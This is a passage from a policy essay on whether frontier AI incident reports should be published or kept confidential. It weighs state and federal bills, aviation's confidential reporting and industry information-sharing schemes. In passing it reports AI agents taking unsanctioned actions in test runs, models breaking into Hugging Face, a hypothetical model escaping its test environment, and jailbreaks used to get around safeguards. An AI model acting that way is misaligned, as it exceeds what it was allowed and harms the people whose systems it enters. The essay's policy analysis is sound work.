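The most encouraging evidence comes from a case study of self-driving cars in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). After an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous operations, regulators in several states investigated, and the rest of the industry pulled back. The number of incidents in press reports returned to its earlier level within about a year. The paper attributes this to the companies' combined exposure to regulators, lawsuits and reputational damage. Publicity worked here alongside officials who issued the companies' permits, but the argument for publishing depends on it working where officials are weak.

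A less encouraging example comes from a Stanford group that publishes transparency scores for AI companies and includes Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California report on frontier AI. According to CalMatters, the average score fell over the year before December 2025, and only three of the 13 companies studied regularly reported incidents. Public grading doesn't seem to have embarrassed the companies into doing better. Defenders of confidentiality would add that fear of bad press may make companies report less.

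Hoefer argues that lawmakers need to agree on what has happened before they can decide what to do about AI failures. One strange event is easy to dismiss, but a collection of them can show which safeguards keep failing and which catch the problem in time. Evaluators, insurers and courts could use the same collection. Advocates conclude that there should be a single register that everyone can read.

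Hoefer is writing about reports to the federal government, and his reasoning doesn't quite extend to making them public. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 that include channels for sharing incidents and near misses with them. A common record inside government would meet many of the needs he describes. The case for making that record public depends on how many people who wouldn't otherwise see it have a say in the decisions. H.R. 9477, the more secretive of the two federal bills, would entitle ten of the 535 voting members of Congress to hear about a filing. The other 525 would have to rely on press coverage and whatever those ten chose to tell them when voting on AI laws.

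### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is the closest existing thing to the register that advocates want. Anyone can submit an event, usually by sending in a news article, and volunteers and editors turn submissions into numbered entries. Incident 726, for example, concerns a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise that struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged them 20 feet. Each entry has a title, a short description and a date, and names the alleged developer and deployer and the parties allegedly harmed. The editors attach every press report they receive about the event. Titles often include "allegedly" or "reportedly" because the editors are recording what others have reported and haven't investigated the event themselves.

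The AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues. Its founder, Sean McGregor, co-wrote their paper, which is the best-documented criticism of the database.

The paper tests how much the database misses by comparing it with a mandatory record. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must report the miles they drive. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database gained between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the department received up to 22 collision reports a month.

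Some of that gap is harmless, since nobody expects newspapers to cover every minor collision. The bigger problem is that the two series don't rise and fall together. Their correlation is 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for reporting delays raises it only to 0.20, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. A statistical method found five turning points in the department's series, and three had no counterpart in the database. Press-based counts would therefore have given a lawmaker little help in judging whether self-driving cars were getting safer in a given year.

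Even a complete count of incidents can mislead if it doesn't account for how much the systems are used. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed flat while the cars drove many more miles. The rate per million miles seemed to fall, although the data were too noisy to be sure. Most AI systems have no comparable measure of use, and Abraham and colleagues warn that incident reports alone will probably lead people to think AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only becoming more common.

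People are already relying on the database for conclusions like these. In early 2026 its blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study". This shows demand for a common source of facts, but also that journalists may not check the source's quality closely.

Because the database relies on the press, it is also skewed toward newsworthy failures. A crash in a street makes the news, but a refused housing application usually doesn't unless hundreds of people have the same experience.

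California's collision reporting for self-driving cars offers advocates some encouragement because it already does most of what they are asking for. Reports are mandatory and standardized, and the Department of Motor Vehicles posts them on its website with the companies' names. Companies have kept testing cars in the state anyway. Collisions are an easy case, however, because they happen in public and reading about one doesn't help anyone cause another.

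### Mandatory disclosure and contained failures

Abraham and colleagues propose extending the duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, to incidents of all types. Companies would classify events using a common scheme and report those that met a clear trigger, such as "any unwanted harm to legal rights". Deadlines would run from 24 hours for the most severe events to 15 days for the mildest. Governments would also support independent databases, whose editors could check companies' reports against other evidence. The housing applicant's case would probably be reportable under the legal-rights trigger. But Article 73 reports go to authorities, so the proposal would need a separate publication rule before he could read one.

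*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using investor protection instead. Under a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, a listed company that decides a cyberattack is material, meaning important to investors, must disclose it publicly within four business days. The paper would extend this system to AI risk events, which would get incidents published quickly without a new agency. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, so the rule could soon apply to a leading frontier developer. The weakness is the materiality test, because investors would care about the hospital death but probably not about one man's rent arrears.

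The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes a voluntary federal reporting hub and calls its dataset a national public good. FAS cites both a public list of software flaws and a confidential aviation reporting system as models, so its proposal only partly supports publication. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, a summary of a Bloomberg Law report, describes growing support for a national database, along with skeptics' worries about compliance costs and lawsuits.

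Lemieux and Abouzeid want registers to also count contained cases, in which a system misbehaved but a safeguard or a person stopped it. If a register lists only failures, readers can't tell which safeguards work, and a company that looks hard for trouble will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look. They praise a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, for giving the total number of test runs as well as the number that went wrong. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, a rate readers couldn't have calculated from a list of failures alone.

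They also think that nearly every incident they studied falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. If so, repealing the exemption would release very little information. The changes to the definition between July and September 2025 may have kept more information from the public than the exemption did, though the exemption gets more attention.

### What advocates would withhold

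People who favor publication generally accept some secrecy. The July draft of SB 53, which the same three groups sponsored, let developers redact what they published on the same grounds that state laws allow today. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, mentioned redactions for trade secrets in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters. The SEC's cyberattack rule lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response, and the US Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

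The arguments for publication support publishing a report in full when its details would not help anyone carry out an attack. The report on the refused housing application is a clear example, with the man's name removed. In the hospital case, an advocate could agree to withhold the paragraph about the unguarded account and still insist on publishing the company's name and what the Office did next.

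Abraham and colleagues propose offering companies legal protection to encourage disclosure, such as limited liability when they report near misses. This conflicts a little with the argument about redress, since a person who learns of a harm but can't sue over it gets only part of the benefit advocates promised. The conflict hardly matters for near misses, because nobody has suffered a loss, but it would become serious if legislators extended the protection to incidents with victims.

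Advocates would also need someone other than the company to check the redactions. Extending the FRONTIER Act's review of redactions to incident reports, and letting members of the public request a review, would give advocates much of what they want without requiring companies to publish information that could help someone steal a model.

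## The case for keeping frontier safety reports confidential

Many defenders of confidentiality oppose publishing any version of the reports, so an independent check on redactions wouldn't satisfy them. They expect developers who know outsiders can't read their reports to tell officials more. Several also want governments to collect far more information about AI failures than any US state now requires.

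On 25 June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous activity (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). He argues that the government needs this information to act quickly when an advanced system goes wrong (Office of Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto proposes that Congress create a voluntary national hub where companies, whistleblowers and injured people could all report incidents, with confidentiality guaranteed by statute. He argues that without such guarantees, registers mostly collect incidents that the media have already covered.

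Researchers have made similar proposals, and Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected several of them on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Their collection includes Luke Muehlhauser's 2023 suggestion that regulators could keep many incidents confidential. It also includes a 2023 survey on good practice at AI companies, in which 96 percent of 51 respondents agreed with a statement that companies should report accidents and near misses to appropriate government bodies and to each other, but which didn't mention the public.

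Few of these people want secrecy everywhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation also backed a Senate bill that would have created a public database of AI incidents. The group complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply.

The phrase "sensitive information" covers five reasons for secrecy, and each would justify withholding different parts of a report for a different length of time.

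### Details that help attackers

In the hospital case, the engineer's paragraph about the unguarded account is the clearest candidate for secrecy. Stein-Perlman and colleagues warn that sharing an active threat before anyone has fixed it is dangerous. That justifies withholding the paragraph until the developer has fixed the weakness and other developers have checked for the same one, which might take a few weeks. It doesn't justify withholding the company's name or the patient's death, which are of little use to a thief.

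Other details might have to stay secret for much longer. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that developers can patch a security hole, but a model's own misbehavior is probabilistic and harder to fix. If the gang used a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, to make the model write its attack software, the same technique might work on other companies' models for years. It would work on the stolen copy indefinitely, since the developer can't update that copy.

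Even then, a company could say how serious the jailbreak was without describing it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, has drafted a scale that would help. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

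### National security

National security can justify withholding facts that would be useless to a criminal. Suppose intelligence officers suspect that a foreign government paid the gang. If that government learned when the developer noticed the theft, it might work out how its operation was discovered. Officials could have good reason to hide that date for decades, but they would have to make that judgment, because the company wouldn't know what the intelligence officers knew.

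This reason can also justify secrecy within government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers might tell only some agencies about capabilities that could help people build weapons. For example, a health department doesn't need the results of a test on pathogen design.

But governments also need to learn from one another's failures. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which countries would agree on categories of AI incident and securely exchange information about them. He wanted it to include near misses that existing rules don't require anyone to report, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. A government that classified every serious failure would have little to contribute to such an exchange.

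### Trade secrets

Frontier developers compete on how they build their models, and Kolt and colleagues worry that competitors could exploit what a company reports. But an incident report needs little of this information. Kolt and colleagues would have the report describe the hazardous use of a model and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing resources and data. In the engineer's six pages, a trade-secret claim might cover a few lines about how the company stores its weights. The claim would last as long as those lines were useful to competitors, perhaps a year or two in this industry.

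Companies decide what to call a trade secret, which weakens the trade secret argument for confidentiality. CalMatters reported that even the incident information that reaches California's legislators may be missing passages that companies call trade secrets. Trade secrets also do not explain a full exemption for incident reports, since, according to the California Senate press release on SB 53, legislators relied on redaction to protect intellectual property in the safety documents that developers publish.

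### Frank reports of embarrassing failures

A company's fear of embarrassment could justify withholding far more of the six pages than any of these reasons could. Brundage and colleagues, in a 2020 paper that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote at length, explain that the company disclosing an incident gets the bad publicity while everyone else shares the benefit. A developer that expected press coverage might therefore send officials the vaguest paragraph the law allows. Kolt and colleagues add that companies might test their models less thoroughly if they had to disclose the results.

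On this reasoning, officials should withhold the company's name and anything that would let readers guess it. Because there are so few frontier developers, that could mean withholding most of the report. The secrecy also has no obvious end date, because the next company to have an accident will look at how officials treated the last one.

Protecting a company's reputation isn't a security reason for confidentiality, and a company that asks for it stands to benefit. Advocates of publication hope that embarrassment will make companies more careful. The argument for protecting reputations therefore depends entirely on whether secrecy produces better reports. Wei and Heim cite research showing that individual workers hold back reports because they fear reprisals, but found little research on anonymity when the law requires companies to report. A nurse who admits a mistake can lose her job, and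 it isn't clear that a large company responds to the risk of bad press in the same way.

Companies also help write the rules. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers, presumably including Anthropic, to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and would override some state laws on incident reporting. Anthropic knows more than most legislators about how AI systems fail, but legislators should check for themselves how much secrecy developers need.

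Fear of the agency that receives a report can discourage frankness as much as fear of the press. Robusto would put his hub in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly because NIST doesn't regulate anyone. People could give their names to the hub's staff alone, and the form would allow a lot of detail but require very little. Wei and Heim also think that people may trust an agency more with their reports if it can't punish them. By that logic, Illinois has made it especially difficult to report frankly, because every incident report there goes to the Attorney General, who can sue.

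Robusto weakens his case a little by citing the National Vulnerability Database as a successful confidential system, since it is a public list of software flaws.

### Fear that a report becomes evidence

A frank account of the hospital attack would record what failed, when the company noticed, and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that such an account could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next attack. The voluntary federal practices published in October 2026 ask companies to preserve evidence, analyze root causes and write after-action reports, so the companies that follow them most carefully will create the most material for a lawsuit.

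This could justify withholding all six pages, including the parts that pose no security risk, but only until any lawsuits are over or the time limit for bringing one has passed, which usually takes years.

Legislators could solve this problem without secrecy by barring courts from using a report against the company that filed it, while still letting the public read it. H.R. 9477, Moran's bill, combines such a bar with secrecy. Kolt and colleagues propose "safe harbors", rules that would shield companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme, and point to precedents in environmental and financial regulation. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, the AI governance think tank GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbors for candid early reports. Publication would still hurt the company somewhat, since a plaintiff who had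 read the report would know what to look for.

The protection a company gets should depend on whether anyone was hurt. Wei and Heim find a consensus that regulators shouldn't punish companies or people for reporting their own near misses. For deaths and serious injuries, the industries they studied generally require reports, which can lead to regulatory action. They note that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because anyone who expects a fine has a reason not to report. Governments may therefore need two systems. The hospital death would then go into the one for accountability, where the company would have a weaker claim to secrecy.

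### What the large developers tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). In the Forum's terms, an incident report is a formal notice that a company sends to an authority, usually because the law requires it, after an event that meets a set definition. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings and warnings among companies, researchers and governments, often before anything has gone wrong.

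The hospital death belongs in a formal report. But if another developer had noticed strangers trying to get into a similar unguarded account a month earlier and had locked them out, the Forum would generally prefer that developer to warn others through a voluntary channel. It argues that broad legal duties would bury important reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It also wants lawmakers to ensure that taking part in such exchanges doesn't by itself trigger a reporting duty. If a note to another firm could start a 72-hour reporting deadline, lawyers would want to approve every note.

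The drawback is that companies decide which warnings officials hear about. GovAI disagrees with the Forum and wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory. It cites the Hugging Face break-in, which Californian officials said did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

The Forum's own channel rests on an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

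- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to get unauthorized access to a model or tamper with it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Companies may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and fixing their own weaknesses. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

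*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum plans to invite other frontier developers and to share tools that are too dangerous to publish. Outsiders can't check much of this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, called the details of how the agreement worked "unclear", based on the 2025 announcement. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which isn't a member, systematically shares information about failures with other companies.

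The Frontier Model Forum's warning that firms will stop sharing if they fear penalties, rivals or lawsuits is about voluntary exchange. Legislators can't simply apply it to reports required by law, although a company could still make those reports less informative. The Forum's brief doesn't argue that officials should keep formal reports from the public, and the Forum doesn't claim that its channel can replace reports to government. At a NIST workshop two days after publishing the brief, it described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

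### What a promise of secrecy lets a law demand

Confidentiality may also let governments ask for information that companies would never agree to publish. Kolt and colleagues want developers to describe their current and upcoming training runs to government, including the data and the goals they train the model toward. A public register could hardly require this, because every competitor would read the descriptions. Kolt and colleagues also want developers to send complete reports of break-ins and near misses to officials, vetted outside experts and other developers that contribute reports.

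Near misses matter because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. A law that covers only deaths and injuries would leave out most of the incidents that people could learn from. GovAI also wants reports on incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, when outsiders may be unable to tell that anything is wrong.

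H.R. 9477 fits this argument well because it combines a broad reporting duty, which covers near misses, with the strongest protection for companies in any of the US texts. California's law fits it less well. An earlier draft would have made developers publish their assessments of risk from internal use, so the law's confidential summaries are less of an exchange of secrecy for access to unfinished work than they seem. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, which left companies with less to report as well as more secrecy.

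*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state exempts each incident report in full from public disclosure but requires little more than a short statement in return. If legislators want to justify that exemption by the information it lets them demand, they should require the engineer's six pages.

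## The case for confidential reports and published lessons

Some people accept most of the case for secrecy but want published lessons in return, which no state law requires. They would let a company send all six pages to an office that keeps them confidential, provided the office publishes advice based on the reports it receives, in enough detail for others to use. After the hospital attack, the office might warn that thieves had copied a developer's weights through a forgotten account without two-factor authentication, and explain how to find such accounts. Other developers could check for similar accounts the same afternoon without learning whose weights were stolen.

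Such a warning would tell the public far more than the anonymized yearly totals in the state laws. It would do little for the patient's family, who want to know which company to hold responsible. It wouldn't pay the housing applicant's arrears either, although a bulletin about software that confuses people with the same name might protect the next applicant. Supporters argue that preventing the next failure matters most and that prevention rarely requires names. They usually cite an American aviation reporting system that has run for fifty years.

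### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

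In April 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary program that asked pilots to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licenses. By August the FAA had signed an agreement for NASA to receive the reports instead, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after he briefly entered a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. A controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out the crucial words and he thought he had permission to enter. Nothing came of it, but he reported it because the same combination of ambiguous wording and overlapping calls could mislead another pilot in worse conditions.

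The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens to a report like his. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to call with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. The analysts delete anything in the account that might identify the reporter or anyone else mentioned. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone.

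The FAA can still learn of a violation in other ways, for example from a radar record. If it does, the pilot can produce the stamped strip as proof of having filed. The FAA may then record that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. The strip works a bit like an insurance certificate, and the insurance has conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and it didn't show that the pilot was unqualified.
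- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have noticed it.

In an early version of the rules, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved in a reported incident, but the current waiver protects only the person who files the report.

Confidentiality also does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to report these to ASRS. If they do, NASA forwards accident reports, with names, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and publishes its findings. It sends crime reports to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

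Under these limits, ASRS would not protect a report on the hospital attack, because someone died. It would protect a report from a developer that had found strangers trying to get into a similar account a month earlier and locked them out. That developer would be in the same position as the crew that missed the mountain. Yet three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state AI laws require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so ASRS would turn away most of the reports that California, New York and Illinois keep closed. Aviation's rules on confidential reporting therefore don't support exempting most of those reports from disclosure.

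### What NASA receives and what it publishes

In its early days ASRS received about 400 reports a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month. NASA now says ASRS usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. The February 2026 total was lower, at 8,846, and just over half of those reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots.

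Few of the confidential aviation safety reports sent to NASA lead to a formal warning. In February NASA sent 36 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard, including 13 about airport facilities or procedures. It puts the reports it considers most useful, without identifying details, in an online database that anyone can search. It also prints excerpts in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, which gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. The database is good for learning how a mistake happens, but a researcher can't use it to work out how common the mistake is, because people choose whether to report and NASA chooses what to post.

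NASA credits the reports with helping to shape several safety measures, including a 1981 rule that restricts distractions in the cockpit. NASA also admits that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The reporting figures are better evidence because they show that people keep sending reports. In 2021 the FAA wrote that NASA had never breached the reports' confidentiality.

### Europe's duty to report

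Reporting to NASA is voluntary for American pilots, but European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, makes some reports compulsory. Many aviation workers, including pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, must report events that may pose a significant safety risk within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. Anyone can also report less serious events voluntarily. An employer whose analysis identifies a risk must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months.

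The regulation provides for two levels of de-identification. "Disidentified" reports omit the names and addresses of individuals. National authorities may not put personal details in their databases, but they can still see which airline was involved. "Anonymisation" also removes the organization's name and any details from which a reader could infer who reported. Each member state must publish a safety review at least once a year that uses anonymized information, and may also publish individual anonymized reports. Manufacturers, airlines and aviation researchers can request data from a central European repository, but members of the public can't, so ordinary readers get less than they do from NASA's database.

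Subject to national criminal law, authorities must not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they learned about only from a report. Employers may not punish staff for reporting. Neither protection covers deliberate misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

An AI law on this pattern would require the engineer who noticed the unguarded account to report it, and would protect her job when she did. Officials would know the developer's name, but the published report would name neither the developer nor the engineer. The US state laws already require reports and keep them confidential, so legislators would mainly have to add the published reports and stronger protection for individuals.

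### Three designs for AI

In 2024 Kolt and colleagues proposed "differential disclosure", in which a developer sends different parts of its safety information to different readers. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), where companies would pool reports about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In September GovAI published its recommendations on investigating incidents.

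In the American aviation system, NASA receives the reports, removes the names and decides what to publish. The designs for AI reporting divide these jobs differently or leave some unassigned.

| Design | Who receives reports | Who removes names | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | NASA | NASA |
| Differential disclosure | Government; for some information, also other developers and outside experts | Not settled | No public release planned |
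| SAFE (draft) | An exchange run by its members | Not settled in detail | Each member for its own report; the exchange for general advice |
| GovAI's recommendations | Government authorities | Not specified | Not specified; lessons go to the industry |

Under differential disclosure, only officials would learn how a company builds and deploys its models. Outside experts and other developers would also receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but developers would have to contribute their own to get it. Officials would see company names, which could be removed from the versions others receive. Kolt and colleagues admit that the line between the two kinds of information is hard to draw, since a method for making a model behave well is both a safeguard and a commercial asset. They also suggest that developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they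 take part in good faith.

This design shares the lessons only with insiders. A hospital's head of IT would not learn about the unguarded account, or the software the gang built with the stolen model, unless an official decided to pass on a warning. Kolt and colleagues therefore offer more support for the middle position's confidential reports than for its published lessons.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

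The SAFE draft comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organizations formed on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face helped write the draft, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example of what the drafters have in mind.

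Members would have to report an AI system that gets into someone else's computers without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report some near misses. Under the proposed timetable in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would notify affected organizations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate", and describe its repairs within 90 days. Customers would hear of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

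The 30-day report goes further than ASRS, which never requires the reporter to publish anything. If the hospital case came under SAFE, the patient's family might have an account of the attack within a month. But the duty to publish is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company's lawyers could probably find such a constraint after any fatal attack. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that deadlines which assume a company has already found the root cause can produce premature and unreliable reports.

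Accascina likes the comparison with ASRS but thinks SAFE lacks its most important part, an independent operator. NASA, which runs ASRS, is a public body that neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. SAFE's own members would run the exchange, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". He wants public bodies such as the OECD to help define what counts as an incident and to distribute the lessons, without access to confidential reports. His rule for publication is "reports confidential, lessons public", with exceptions that are "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". A company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it wouldn't be the sole judge of what was safe to publish.

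The reports would also be much harder to strip of names than a pilot's account of a misheard radio call, because members would preserve prompts, records of each step the agent took, permissions and login credentials. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain. The list includes the agent's memory and the tools it used, and the experts warned that such reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. An exchange that collects credentials and message histories would have far more to guard than NASA, which protects pilots partly by not keeping their names.

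Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software around an agent, which can see everything the agent does, is its "flight recorder". In aviation, accident investigators use flight recorders, while ASRS relies on written accounts from people who were there. Under the SAFE draft, companies would assemble the kind of evidence that crash investigators use, without the legal protection that pilots get for their written accounts. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, from a software company's newsletter, quotes the draft as saying that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same records.

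Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But the companies with the most to disclose hadn't joined. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance had more than 120 members by early August, not including OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### GovAI's investigators

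A GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara borrows more from accident investigation than from ASRS. It recommends that governments require independent investigations of serious incidents and of sufficiently serious near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an action to the agent that took it. After an investigation, the developer would produce a plan to fix the failure, someone would check that the developer had carried it out, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

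Kara cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules didn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.

Rules on preserving data matter because evidence can disappear before anyone knows it is needed. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent might go unnoticed for longer.

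GovAI's recommendations would produce better lessons than SAFE's draft because someone other than the company would establish what went wrong. The recommendations are less clear about who would get to read those lessons. Sharing "across industry" could mean a public bulletin or a message to six companies. If only the companies received the message, officials would still have to warn hospitals separately.

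### Too few companies

The comparison with aviation may fail because ASRS serves a huge number of pilots, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Immunity is valuable to pilots, who can lose their income if the FAA suspends their licenses, and the FAA gives up very little by offering it. A large AI developer has less to fear from fines than from lawsuits and bad publicity, and a regulator can't protect it from those. Legislators could block the lawsuits, but then people like the patient's family couldn't sue.

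The conditions of the FAA's waiver also fit a person better than a company. The word "inadvertent" applies easily to a pilot who misheard a radio call, but less easily to a company where a manager refused a security team's request for money to fix the account. The condition about the previous five years would be even harder for a company to meet. A careful pilot may never break a rule, but a company with thousands of staff and millions of users could lose its protection after its first offense and then have little reason to report the next one.

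Frontier AI developers are also harder to anonymize than airline pilots. Thousands of pilots report to NASA each month, so a report with the name removed is hard to trace to any one of them. Few companies develop frontier models, so a reader who learns that a model's weights were stolen has only a short list of companies to consider.

One reply is to protect the people who report instead of their companies, since there are few frontier developers but they employ thousands of engineers. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes whistleblower protection for employees who confidentially report dangers to a federal hub. It mentions allegations that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from disclosing problems. An engineer has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator, so the law would have to protect her from being fired or sued, as Europe's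 aviation rules partly do. Readers might still guess which company she worked for. That would matter less if the law protected her rather than the company, although colleagues might well guess her name too.

Governments could also reward companies with information. Croxton and colleagues suggest giving contributors earlier or fuller access to the hub's data if they let the hub circulate redacted versions of their own incidents. Kolt and colleagues would similarly limit sharing to developers that contribute. This incentive could work well in a small industry, since companies that build similar systems are likely to have similar weaknesses. It would appeal least to the company with the best security, which has the least to learn from the others.

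A wider membership would also help keep reporting companies anonymous. SAFE is meant for companies that use AI agents as well as those that build them, and a great many companies use them. Almost any of them could have reported an agent that got into a customer's database by mistake, but few companies have frontier weights to be stolen. The middle position is therefore weakest for the cases that the state laws were written to cover.

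### A laboratory has no radar

Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's essay, noted that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing even if no pilot files a report, but nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of its systems. He pointed out that Anthropic hadn't looked through its own logs until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He also doubted that legislators would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of such disclosures.

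A waiver is valuable only if someone else might notice the violation. A pilot who strays into closed airspace knows that a controller may have noticed, and has ten days to file a report and get a stamped strip as proof. If a model gets out of its test environment but stays inside the company's network, the only evidence may be in logs that the company controls, so a waiver may be worth nothing to the company.

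Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company could leave out anything it wanted to hide.

Fear of being caught can't explain all the reports that NASA's ASRS receives. In February 2026 it received 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics, and many of these must have described things that no radar could show. Many people who work on aircraft also have a personal reason to want them safe, because they are on board. It's less clear that staff at an AI company feel the same about a hospital they have never heard of, though some have risked their careers to raise concerns.

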